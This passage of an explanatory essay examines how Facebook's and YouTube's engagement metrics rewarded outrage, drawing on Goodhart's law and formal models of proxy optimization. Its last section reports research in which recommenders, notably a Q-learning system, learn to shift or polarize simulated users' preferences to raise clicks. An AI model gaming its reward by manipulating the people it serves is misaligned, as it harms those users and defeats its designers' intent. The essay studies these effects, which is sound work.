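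These are parties' accounts of their own behavior, and a party that campaigns harshly has a reason to blame an algorithm. For a Washington Post story carried by Stars and Stripes (2021), the social media analyst Dominik Batorski examined Polish parties' posts. He found that negative posts were more likely to get many shares after 2018, whereas a mix of positive and negative posts had done well earlier. This fits the complaints, but Civic Platform, the main opposition party, had turned more negative in 2015, when it lost elections, and the governing Law and Justice party became more positive on its main page after 2018. Batorski counted only official pages, and much of the parties' online fighting happened elsewhere.

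Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak (2025), in *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement*, studied about 6 million Facebook posts by 97 media organizations in six countries, including Poland and Spain, and found that negative posts drew less engagement than other posts. This is evidence against a general rule that negative posts get more engagement on Facebook. It doesn't directly contradict the Polish staff, because the data cover 2020 to 2024 and exclude the parties.

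### Reshares and downstream MSI

Facebook's researchers traced much of the problem to reshares. They wrote in memos that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent" among reshared posts. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster.

Later, his colleagues focused on a part of the ranking called downstream MSI. Ordinary MSI ranking scored a post by how likely a user was to interact with it. Downstream MSI also counted the comments and reshares that the software predicted as the post passed from that user to friends, and then to their friends.

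In an example with invented numbers, Anna has a 10% chance of writing a significant comment on her sister's holiday photo. Such a comment is worth 30 points, so the photo scores 3. She has only a 1% chance of resharing a rumor about a local politician, and a reshare is worth 5 points, which gives the rumor 0.05. But the software predicts that if she reshares it, the argument among her friends and their friends will earn 1,000 points. One percent of that is 10, so the rumor scores 10.05 and ranks above the photo. Facebook has not published how it combined the downstream estimate with the rest of the score, but the example shows how a post can reach someone's feed because of how other people are expected to react to it.

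In early tests, false content spread less when Facebook reduced downstream MSI for civic and health posts. Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. The integrity team, which worked on the quality and trustworthiness of content, wanted to extend it to all posts. Anna Stepanov, who led the effort, presented the proposal to Zuckerberg and reported his answer to colleagues in an April 2020 memo. She wrote that he didn't think they "could go broad". He was open to testing the idea, but they wouldn't launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

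This is Stepanov's summary of what Zuckerberg said, and nobody has published a recording or his own notes. If her account is accurate, the condition was hard to meet. Facebook had presumably included downstream MSI because it increased comments and reshares, so removing it would tend to lower MSI even if the lost comments were all abusive.

Limiting the change to civic and health posts also left gaps. *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated and now public internal post by Facebook staff working on societal violence, explains that the classifier for civic posts missed a lot in many countries at risk of unrest. The team planned a one-month test in most of the highest-risk countries outside the United States. For one group, ranking would no longer use downstream MSI for shares on any content, and two other groups would get different limits on reshares. The team would then measure inflammatory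 content and misinformation, along with MSI and visits. Staff on the project preferred such changes partly because they altered how posts spread without anyone judging individual posts.

Facebook also defended against harmful posts by demoting them, but this sometimes failed. When its software flagged a post as possibly harmful, it could cut the post's score in half. An average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. A post with a score that high stayed at the top of the feed even after its score was halved, Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in the Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*.

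In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told the Journal that for sensitive subjects such as politics the disadvantages of engagement-based metrics outweighed the benefits. Facebook's later ranking changes affected news more broadly. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) describes the decline, with reactions as a proxy for views.

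### From five likes to none

In 2017, before MSI, Facebook gave reaction emojis five times the weight of a like, reasoning that choosing an emoji takes slightly more effort and so suggests a stronger feeling. In a message reproduced by Nieman Lab (2021), a staff member asked at the time whether this would fill the feed with controversial rather than agreeable posts, and a colleague replied, "It's possible."

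According to Merrill and Oremus, Facebook then lowered the weight of all emoji reactions to four points in 2018. In 2019 its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on low-quality civic news, civic and health misinformation, and posts opposing vaccines. By July, staff were circulating a proposal to cut the weight of several reactions to that of a like or to zero. Someone stopped it at the last minute, and a staff member later wrote that "the voice of caution won out" by not distinguishing between emotions. Another attempt later that year also failed.

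Further research found that people consistently disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts, and in 2020 Facebook cut all reactions to 1.5 points. CBS dates this cut to January and says it was from five points, not four. In September 2020 Facebook set "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. Staff had discussed with the communications department whether zero or 0.5 would be easier to defend outside the company.

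Company data scientists then found that users were getting less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence. People were as active on Facebook as before. Merrill and Oremus concluded that "there wasn't a trade-off after all", but they don't report how large the reductions were or how the data scientists measured them. Around the same time, Facebook also stopped counting single-character comments and was reducing political content ahead of the American election. If the data scientists compared the feed before and after, without a control group, some of the improvement may have come from those changes.

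Anger was also the reaction people used least. According to a 2020 document, people clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, "love" 11 billion times and "like" 63 billion times. Even at five points each, the angry clicks would have contributed about 2 billion points a week, compared with 55 billion from "love" and 63 billion from likes. It therefore seems doubtful that the emoji made Facebook as a whole angrier.

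But the angry clicks were concentrated on the posts that the integrity team was trying to contain, where they could decide the order. Their rarity overall may also explain why Facebook could stop counting them without losing activity. In the invented example, setting the weight of "angry" to zero lowers the quarrelsome post from 1,540 points to 1,240, still far above the family photo's 500. The weight on comments was the bigger problem, and it was harder to remove because Facebook wanted more comments.

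### Local parties in the United States

Researchers outside Facebook found a shift that could fit the memos, though they had no access to the ranking software. Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah (2022), in *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties*, tracked interactions with the posts of more than a thousand county-level parties. Reuning told Kissell (2022), in *New research shows Facebook algorithm change may have helped boost visibility*, that users shared Democratic parties' posts 222,297 times and Republican parties' posts 150,862 times in the first half of 2018. A year later, users shared the Democrats' posts 800,659 times and the Republicans' 1,684,586 times, even though the Democrats posted more often.

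The political scientists used a changepoint model, a statistical method for estimating when a series of numbers shifts, and estimated that the break came in the fall of 2018. They saw no such break on Twitter. Meta, Facebook's parent company, told NBC News that the conclusion was "implausible", according to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* (2022). A spokesperson said that MSI had reduced the amount of public content, including posts from parties, and that the trend coincided with a divisive election cycle.

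The Twitter comparison weakens the election explanation, since an election should affect both sites, though the two have different users. The timing is harder for the researchers to explain. Facebook launched MSI in January, and Democratic pages were still ahead by almost half over the next six months. If the ranking caused the break, either a later adjustment was responsible or Republican pages or their followers took time to respond. The data also measure shares, which a post can gain without Facebook showing it to more people. Reuning acknowledged that he and his colleagues could not say what caused the change without access to the algorithm.

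Republicans complained that the new ranking worked against them. Brad Parscale, who had run Donald Trump's digital campaign in 2016, called "healthy" a cover word for reducing the spread of conservative videos. Party leaders took their objections to Facebook in June 2018. The conservative site Breitbart lost 46% of its traffic in the first half of that year, while ABC News lost 12%.

### Facebook's defense

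Facebook's main argument was that a company interested only in profit would not have made the change. In October 2021, after Haugen testified to Congress, Zuckerberg wrote to his staff that Facebook had shown fewer viral videos even though it knew people would spend less time on the site (*Mark Zuckerberg's full response re FB whistleblower testimony*). He said the idea that Facebook pushes angry content for profit was "deeply illogical" because advertisers don't want to appear next to such content.

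The lost viewing time is evidence that Facebook gave something up. But the memos described a different fear, that people were commenting and posting less and might leave, and the change helped on those measures. The argument about advertisers also addresses an accusation that staff didn't make in the memos. The researchers wrote that publishers and parties were using outrage to get comments, which can happen without anyone at Facebook wanting it. Backstrom came close to agreeing when he said that any optimization will get "exploited or taken advantage of" in some ways, and that Facebook had an integrity team for this reason.

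Facebook spokespeople said repeatedly that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that partisan divisions in America had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Both statements may be true, and outside experiments have since tested the feed's effect on people's politics, but neither statement settles whether the metric rewarded hostile posts on Facebook itself. A spokesperson also told Fox Business (*Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*) that engaging with friends and family on the platform was better for well-being than the alternative. That claim supports the purpose of the change more than the decision to give angry and loving emoji five points each.

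Zuckerberg also warned that attacking companies for studying their own effects would teach them it was safer not to look. The former YouTube executive's account of lawyers advising against searching for bad videos suggests his worry was reasonable. Outsiders know more about Facebook's mistakes than its competitors' partly because Facebook's researchers investigated them, so a longer list of documented failings doesn't show that Facebook's ranking was worse.

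In February 2026 Narayanan testified in a New Mexico court that Meta used "meaningful social interactions" to track engagement and that the term misled users, according to Hughes (2026), in *For Meta, ‘meaningful' interactions linked to engagement, expert tells N.M. court*. In the state's case over the risks that Meta's platforms pose to children, a jury agreed that the company had made false or misleading statements, according to an Associated Press report carried by DRG News (2026).

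## How can a metric reward a harm that nobody specified?

Facebook's data scientists wrote that the 2018 ranking change had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news, as Hagey and Horwitz reported. Theorists have described several ways a metric can produce such effects without anyone intending them. Four are relevant to feeds: selection on a noisy proxy, omissions from the metric, conflicting preferences within a user, and adaptation by the people who post. All four rest on assumptions that may not hold for a particular feed, so those assumptions have to be checked for each feed.

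### Selecting on a noisy proxy

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a paper on British monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular form of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four effects that go by this name. The simplest, regressional Goodhart, is that the item with the top score on an imperfect measure probably owes part of that score to the imperfection.

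Suppose that a post's engagement is the sum of its value to the reader (V) and its provocation (P), meaning its power to annoy people into responding:

engagement = V + P

Both vary from post to post along independent bell curves (normal distributions) centered on zero. V has a standard deviation of 1 and P has a standard deviation of 2, so posts differ more in how provocative they are than in how valuable they are. The reader gains V but loses half of P:

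benefit to the reader = V − P/2

A random post has an expected benefit of zero, but the feed shows the post with the highest engagement. Provocation accounts for 4 of the 1² + 2² = 5 units of variance in engagement, so on average it contributes 80% of a high score. For a post with score E, the expected benefit is 0.2E − 0.8E/2 = −0.2E.

| Posts to choose from | Expected score of the top post | Value | Provocation | Benefit to the reader |
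|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 3.44 | 0.69 | 2.75 | −0.69 |
| 1,000 | 7.25 | 1.45 | 5.80 | −1.45 |

The most engaging post out of 1,000 is more valuable than the most engaging out of 10, but it is also so much more provocative that it leaves the reader worse off. An engineer who measured the correlation between engagement and value would find it to be about 0.45 and might reasonably feel reassured.

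Facebook had over a thousand candidate posts for each user, so the last row is the realistic one. Better predictions also make selection stronger. If the software's predictions had a correlation of 0.5 with actual engagement, the expected loss among 1,000 posts would be half as large, about 0.72. A company that improved its model without changing its metric would move toward the full loss.

The result depends on how much provocation hurts the reader. If each unit reduces the reader's benefit by c instead of one half, the expected benefit is E(1 − 4c)/5, which is negative only when c is above a quarter. If provocation does no harm, the top post out of 1,000 brings a benefit of 1.45, which is far below its score of 7.25 but much better than a random post. The result also depends on how much provocation varies between posts. If its standard deviation were 1 and each unit still reduced the benefit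 by one half, the expected benefit would be +0.25E, and stronger selection would help the reader.

So noise alone leads to disappointment, and selection does net harm only if whatever inflates the score is bad enough and varies enough. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum post, objects that the regressional type doesn't feel like what the original law was about. That seems right, since Goodhart described a relationship that breaks down, but in this example the relationship between engagement and value stays the same however hard the feed selects.

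The bell curves are also an assumption, and probably a generous one. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguished a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They proved that which form applies depends on how common extreme gaps between measure and goal are. If a few posts have enormous scores for reasons unrelated to value, stronger selection mostly finds those posts. Facebook's feed, which had a few posts with billion-point scores, may have been like this, but nobody has published how valuable users found those posts.

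*Embedded Agency (2019)*, a work on the theory of artificial agents, describes the regressional type as seemingly the easiest to beat, because someone who knows how noisy a measure is can discount it. In the example, an engineer who knew both standard deviations and how much harm provocation does would work out −0.2E and stop ranking by engagement, but a company that knew all this would hardly need a proxy.

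In extremal Goodhart, optimization moves a system out of the range in which people observed the relationship between the metric and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than its design allows. Someone who watches videos for half an hour may well be enjoying them more than someone who leaves after five minutes, but a sixth hour of watching is much weaker evidence of greater enjoyment. In causal Goodhart, the intervention changes the relationship, as when people build so many windmills that they slow the wind. A long comment thread on Facebook may once have been a fair sign of friendship. When the ranking began to favor posts that drew comments, Facebook could get more comments without more friendship.

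A company could look for a noisy-proxy problem by asking users to rate posts across the full range of predicted engagement, including posts that normally rank too low for anyone to see. If ratings keep rising up to the highest scores, the problem is absent. Zuckerberg and Goodrow disagreed about almost exactly this question for borderline content.

### Leaving things out of the metric

A noise-free metric can still do harm if it omits something that matters. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. A limited resource means the world can't have unlimited amounts of them all. The person gives a machine a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and the machine keeps raising the proxy's value.

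They prove in their first theorem that if this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could give up a little of it, use the freed resource for an attribute that the proxy includes, and score higher.

Their second theorem gives conditions under which the person's utility eventually falls below any level one cares to name, whichever attributes the proxy includes and whatever method the machine uses:

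- Moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u must be compact (closed and bounded).
- At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

The compactness condition holds, for example, when each additional unit of the resource allocated to an attribute adds less utility than the last, and the attributes combine in a way that meets some technical requirements.

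Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell applied the model to a recommender with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity, and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four. Their squares can't add up to more than 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and limited screen space. The proxy counts only ad revenue and engagement quality. The table uses invented starting levels for a chronological feed and assumes that no attribute can fall below zero.

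| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partly optimized | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Fully optimized | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimization helps at first because the chronological feed does little to promote revenue or good conversations. Total utility then falls while the proxy is still rising. A company that compared the partly optimized feed with the chronological one would correctly find an improvement, and might expect further optimization to bring more.

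Engagement quality in this example is roughly what Facebook hoped to capture with MSI. Adding it to the metric isn't enough, because the feed still depletes whatever the metric leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that, in their example, optimizing any two attributes eventually does harm.

The model assumes that the attributes compete, which needs checking for a real feed. If Facebook cut misinformation without losing activity when it stopped counting angry reactions, then leaving misinformation out of the metric had harmed users for no commercial gain. The theorem also describes only the eventual outcome, not how long the good phase lasts, and a company may never push its metric far enough to end that phase.

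In theory, the machine can also avoid harm if it can keep the omitted attributes exactly where they are, since any gain in the proxy is then a real gain. The person can also keep revising the proxy to count whatever currently matters most, but this works only if the machine doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. A company can check for an omission problem by tracking the things it left out while the metric rises. If they hold steady, the problem is absent, but the check covers only things that somebody thought to measure.

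### Staying longer than one wants

The proxies in these models miss part of what people want. Watch time is also a weak proxy because people often do things they would rather not do. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would move it out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

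They split the user into an impulsive side and a reflective side. The reflective side decides whether to open the app and judges whether the time was worth it. After each item, the impulsive side gets the first say. If the item appeals to it, the user goes on to the next one automatically. Otherwise the reflective side decides whether to leave. Four numbers describe a session:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective side.
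- W is the value of whatever the user would otherwise be doing with the time.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective side still has something to gain from continuing.
- p is the chance that an item triggers the impulse to continue, which Kleinberg and his co-authors call its "moreishness".

The session has two phases. While the reflective side is still interested, which lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, each item brings a net gain of v − W. After that the user gains nothing more but stays for as long as the impulse holds, which is another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of them costs W. Adding the phases gives:

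expected items in a session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the second result is negative, the user stays away. Suppose v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, and the platform makes its content harder to stop consuming without making it better.

| p | Items per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
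| 0.9 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

Sessions get steadily longer and less valuable to the user, until the user suddenly quits. The longest possible session leaves the user with no net value. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this holds for any starting numbers, as long as only p changes and the user gained something to begin with.

Now suppose the platform leaves p at zero and finds content that people stay interested in for longer, so that q rises from 0.8 to 0.9. The average session again has ten items, but its net value is 10. Session length is the same in both cases, so the platform can't tell from it whether users are gaining a lot or nothing.

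If more moreish items are also more valuable, a platform can serve its users better by showing more of them, up to a point. Suppose v rises from 2 toward 3 as p rises from 0 toward 1. The user's net value is highest, at about 6.5, when p is 0.55 and the session has a little over six items. A platform that maximizes session length raises p further, to about 0.9, which lengthens the session to over fourteen items and reduces the user's net value to zero.

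Maximizing engagement can also leave users worse off when they aren't acting on impulse, if the content holds them longer but gives them less value. In the model, an item type with v = 3 and q = 0.5 holds a user for two items and gives a net value of 4, while a type with v = 1.5 and q = 0.8 holds the user for five items and gives 2.5. Kleinberg and his co-authors give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. They prove that whenever the content that maximizes engagement leaves users worse off than the best available content, it is either more moreish or holds interest longer at a lower value per item.

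In the same model, engagement is a good guide when no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. Maximizing session length then gives users nearly the best result available. The model assumes that the platform wants only to make its users happy, so the harm does not come from greed. Goodrow, who had campaigned for watch time at YouTube, gave feedback on the paper.

Their assumption that the reflective side speaks for the whole person is disputable, since someone may plan to learn a language and be right to watch football instead. They also assume that users can estimate how much they will get out of a visit. Economists have documented self-control problems with social media, but the model alone doesn't show how common they are.

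A platform could look for moreishness by asking people to rate whole sessions. If content is less moreish than it is interesting (q above p), ratings should eventually rise with session length, and if it is more moreish they should eventually fall. A platform could also insert reminders to take a break and conclude that its content is moreish if many people leave at once. A third sign would be longer sessions combined with fewer visitors. Facebook's 2018 change did fairly well on this last test, since time spent fell while the number of daily users mostly rose. Its researchers still found outrage, so a feed can pass a test for compulsion and have other side effects that its metric rewards.

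### When producers and users adapt

In the selection example, the feed chooses from a fixed pool of posts, but real publishers can see what does well and produce more of it. Suppose everyone who posts becomes more provocative, raising every post's P by 1. Each post then gains a point of engagement and benefits the reader half a point less. The top post out of 1,000 now harms the reader by 1.95 points instead of 1.45, and a random post does 0.5 points of harm on average instead of none. A company that went back to a chronological feed would still be showing more provocative posts until producers changed their habits again. An A/B test would miss this part of the harm because it affects both groups equally.

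Manheim and Garrabrant call cases in which other people's goals wreck the metric adversarial Goodhart. In one kind, the cobra effect, an incentive makes people care about the metric, and they find a way of raising it that its designer hadn't considered. The name comes from a story, possibly a legend, about British officials in India who paid for dead cobras until people began to breed them. Facebook's offer of reach in return for comments fits this pattern, as the Polish parties' shift toward negative posts shows. In another kind, which would include propagandists, people who already have their own aims exploit a metric they know about.

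Producers adapt only if they can see their results, hostile or sensational posts really do better, and they care enough about reach to change. The evidence that such posts do better is mixed. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a review, cites findings that moral and emotional wording helped political messages spread, mainly among people who already agreed, and that hostility toward an opposing group strongly predicted engagement. But *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, on the Chinese platform Weibo, notes that the effect of moral and emotional wording varies by subject, and Talaga and colleagues found that negative posts from news organizations drew less engagement than others. The advantage seems to come more from attacks and moral condemnation than from bad news.

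Complaints from producers are better evidence that they adapted than that the ranking caused the adaptation. BuzzFeed's Peretti told Facebook that "fad/junky science" and gross images were also doing well. In discussing the ranking change, Hagey and Horwitz cite Constella Intelligence's finding that the share of insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43%. But the firm measured the 15 months after clashes over Catalan independence in the fall of 2017. Those months include a period before the change, and the dispute would have raised tempers under any ranking. If producers did not adapt to a change of metric, their posts would look about the same before and after it, relative to what they posted on another platform.

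Ordinary users adapt too. *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) used software trained to recognize outrage in two observational studies of 7,331 Twitter users and 12.7 million tweets. It also reports two experiments with 240 participants in total. In the observational studies, people whose outraged tweets drew likes and shares went on to express more outrage. The British Psychological Society's *“Liking” outraged posts encourages people to express more outrage in the future* (2021) compares the likes to a reward that teaches people to repeat the behavior. According to Popular Science's *Social media really is making us more morally outraged*, the people who learned to be more outraged over time were mostly political moderates.

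The experiments strengthen the claim that feedback changes behavior, which tweets alone couldn't settle. They are less informative about ranking, because people also give likes and shares on a chronological feed. An engagement-optimized feed would add to the effect if it showed outraged posts to more people and so brought those posts more likes. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, Luo and colleagues asked people on Twitter how outraged they had felt when writing a message and asked others to judge the same messages. The observers consistently overestimated the outrage. Users who model their behavior on what others seem to feel may therefore be copying more outrage than those people felt.

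A feed can drift toward extremes even if nobody learns anything. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, built a small news site where visitors clicked on an article in a ranked list and could then highlight it, as they might like or share a post. Clicks moved articles up the list. In one version, a highlight was worth 100 extra clicks, and left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning readers had separate rankings. People with more extreme views highlighted more often, so the articles they read rose, and moderates on the same side then saw and read those articles more. In experiments with hundreds of participants, reading became more extreme and more polarized than under a single ranking for everyone that counted only clicks.

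D'Ignazi and colleagues suggest that Facebook's MSI can be read as raising both the weight on active engagement and the degree of personalization. Their experiment changed both at once, at extreme settings, so it can't show how much each contributed to the effect. It also measured what people read, not what they came to believe. The mechanism requires extreme users to be more active than others. A platform could rule it out by showing that they aren't, or by counting each person's responses so that the extra activity cancels out. In this mechanism, the ranking only passes on what some readers already prefer, so whether a recommender can also learn to shift its users' tastes is a separate question.

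### What a designer could have foreseen

By 2012 the general warning was decades old. Goodhart's remark dates from 1975, as does a paper by the management scholar Steven Kerr on "the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B". Economists had been publishing models of people whose own preferences conflict since at least 1981. YouTube also had a more specific warning from 2011, when uploaders quickly exploited a count of clicks, so its engineers could have expected uploaders to adapt to a count of minutes too. They could also have questioned the claim that people who watch more are happier, which Kleinberg and colleagues later showed to be an unsafe assumption.

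A designer in 2012 would have had much more trouble predicting which harms would follow. Misleading thumbnails waste a few seconds each, and watch time was a sensible remedy for them. The designer couldn't have observed a small number of viewers spending hours on conspiracy videos, because YouTube hadn't yet assembled that audience. *Embedded Agency* calls extremal Goodhart harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because of this sort of change. The omitted-attributes theorem and the model of impulsive scrolling were about a decade away.

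Facebook had more warning in January 2018. In 2016, AI researchers had described "negative side effects" as a problem that occurs when designers leave out a feature that turns out to matter. Facebook's own staff had discussed in 2017 whether giving emoji extra weight would favor controversial posts, and Mosseri's promise to keep demoting comment bait implies that the company expected publishers to adapt. Its survey about meaningful interactions apparently didn't cover the content of posts, and Facebook could have noticed that omission before the launch.

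The scale of the reaction was harder to foresee, and so was the way predicted reshares would compound it. James Barnes, who left Facebook in 2019, told Hagey and Horwitz that the platform had become so complex that the company didn't understand how the change might backfire. Brady's study of learned outrage would not appear for another three years. But by the fall of 2018 Facebook no longer had to predict the trouble, because its users, a major publisher and its own researchers were reporting it.

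## Did recommender systems learn to change their users?

In the mechanisms described so far, the ranking selects among posts or rewards people for producing certain kinds. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made a stronger claim in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He wrote that social media algorithms typically maximize clicks, and that the best way to do so is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable," rather than to find items users already like. Since people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, he argued, the algorithm learns to modify the user's mind to increase its reward. He listed a resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

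If Russell is right, the software learned a strategy that worked against its users, and nobody at the company had to devise it. Replacing clicks with a better metric might not help, because a recommender could also raise satisfaction scores by making people easier to satisfy. If he is wrong, the fault lies with the metric and the firm that kept using it.

His argument holds only if several things are all true. What people see must change their tastes, and users with changed tastes must score higher on the metric. Training must also credit the recommender for the change, and the recommender must have learned a strategy that produces it.

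The first step is plausible. Workshop slides from SafeAI (2022) cite a 2012 experiment in which researchers secretly altered people's recorded preferences, and many participants then changed their views to match. The second step needs a correction. A recommender that maximizes clicks gains from users who click more, and predictability helps only if it leads to more clicks, since a user who never clicks is also perfectly predictable. The argument is weakest in its last two steps.

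The forum post *is there evidence that recommender systems are changing* quotes Russell's passage and argues that a sophisticated enough system would change its users, but that this probably isn't happening now. It argues that changing people is hard, so any gain in predictability would be small compared with the noise in the data and the easier gains from showing people what they already like.

### Which systems get credit for a changed user

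YouTube's 2016 ranker was what engineers call myopic. It learned from how long people watched after each click. If a video also made someone more interested in similar videos the following week, the ranker's estimate of that video's worth left out the effect. The ranker would later detect the increased interest and serve more such videos, but nothing in its training connected the change to the video that had caused it.

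Reinforcement learning trains software to choose actions that earn the most reward over a whole sequence. The quantity it maximizes is:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the current recommendation, r₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. At γ = 0 the system is myopic, meaning it optimizes only r₀.

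Suppose a viewer clicks on 40% of cooking videos. The viewer would click on a political video only 10% of the time, but seeing it, even without clicking, would raise their click rate on the next three recommendations to 60%. Over four recommendations, showing only cooking earns 0.4 × (1 + γ + γ² + γ³) and starting with politics earns 0.1 + 0.6 × (γ + γ² + γ³), where γ is the weight the system gives each recommendation relative to the one before it. A myopic system (γ = 0) shows cooking, which earns 0.4 rather than 0.1. A system that counts future clicks equally (γ = 1) starts with politics, which earns 1.9 rather than 1.6. The choice changes when γ is about 0.69.

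The calculation would be the same if the unpopular first video were an introduction to chess that the viewer was later glad to have seen. The return doesn't measure whether a change of taste was good for the person, so a system that maximizes it is rewarded for manipulating people just as it is for teaching them.

Russell was describing the typical system of his time, and most of those were myopic. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a paper by engineers at Google and YouTube, reported that practical recommenders largely estimated the user's immediate response, and that the difficulty of running reinforcement learning at scale had mostly confined it to restricted domains. A learned plan to change users is therefore unlikely to explain most of whatever the feeds of the mid-2010s did to politics.

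A myopic objective is not a complete safeguard, however. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied programs that can improve their scores by changing the data they will later receive. They call an incentive "present" if a behavior would raise the score, and "hidden" if the learning algorithm still doesn't learn that behavior. In one of their tests, a program plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round, so a program that maximizes only its immediate score should never cooperate.

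Ordinary training almost always passed this test. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, which ran many copies of the program in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations the programs often learned to cooperate, even though each copy's own training still ignored the future. Even without an outer loop, Q-learning, a standard method, failed in three of five runs. When a program usually repeats its last move, most of its cooperative moves follow other cooperative moves, so it credits the current move with points that the previous one earned.

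A company that keeps launching whichever ranker does best in A/B tests is running a slow outer loop of its own. If one version happened to shift people's tastes and so raised viewing within two weeks, it would have an advantage in the test, even though no engineer or model had planned the shift. Krueger and his co-authors did not study company launches, so this extends their result by analogy. For the systems of 2019, it is still a more credible route to Russell's conclusion than a click predictor that plans to change its users.

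### Experiments on simulated users

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy simulation of a news site. Showing a group of users an article on a topic always increased the group's interest in that topic, and groups that disliked what they saw visited less. The outer loop made the recommender more accurate, but also made users' interests drift faster and further. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user after a few hundred steps. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time. The researchers stress that they wrote the drift into the simulation, so their result is that a change in the training method can increase it.

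Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tested reinforcement learning on simulated users. Each user's taste was a direction on a circle, and users gradually adopted tastes that the available items would satisfy more easily. At certain points on the circle, users chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement from them there. The researchers compared a myopic recommender, which maximized immediate engagement, with one trained to maximize engagement over the whole interaction.

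The researchers scored the chosen items by the users' tastes at the time, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations.

| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Starting tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

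Reinforcement learning raised engagement by 31% over the myopic system by recommending items that users would originally have found worthless. It drove most users to the same part of the circle. The myopic system pushed them the same way, but less strongly.

The last row shows a recommender that the researchers also rewarded for choosing items the users would have liked under the other two sets of tastes. It stayed much closer to what people had originally wanted, but its engagement was 30% lower than the unpenalized version's. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, though a company that sells advertising might disagree.

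Russell's political example is closer to the simulation in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021). The simulated recommender shows a user 30 articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Seeing an article from the opposing side makes a partisan more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. This rule comes from field research in which exposure to opposing views increased polarization.

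A Q-learning program trained on five such users learned a three-phase plan. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it tested the user with centrist and friendly articles. In the second quarter, it mostly showed articles from the opposing side, which the user rarely clicked on. In the second half, it returned to articles from the user's own side, which now drew more clicks. It mirrored the plan for right-wing users and didn't use it on the centrist, whom it could not polarize. It also used the plan on users who were not part of its training.

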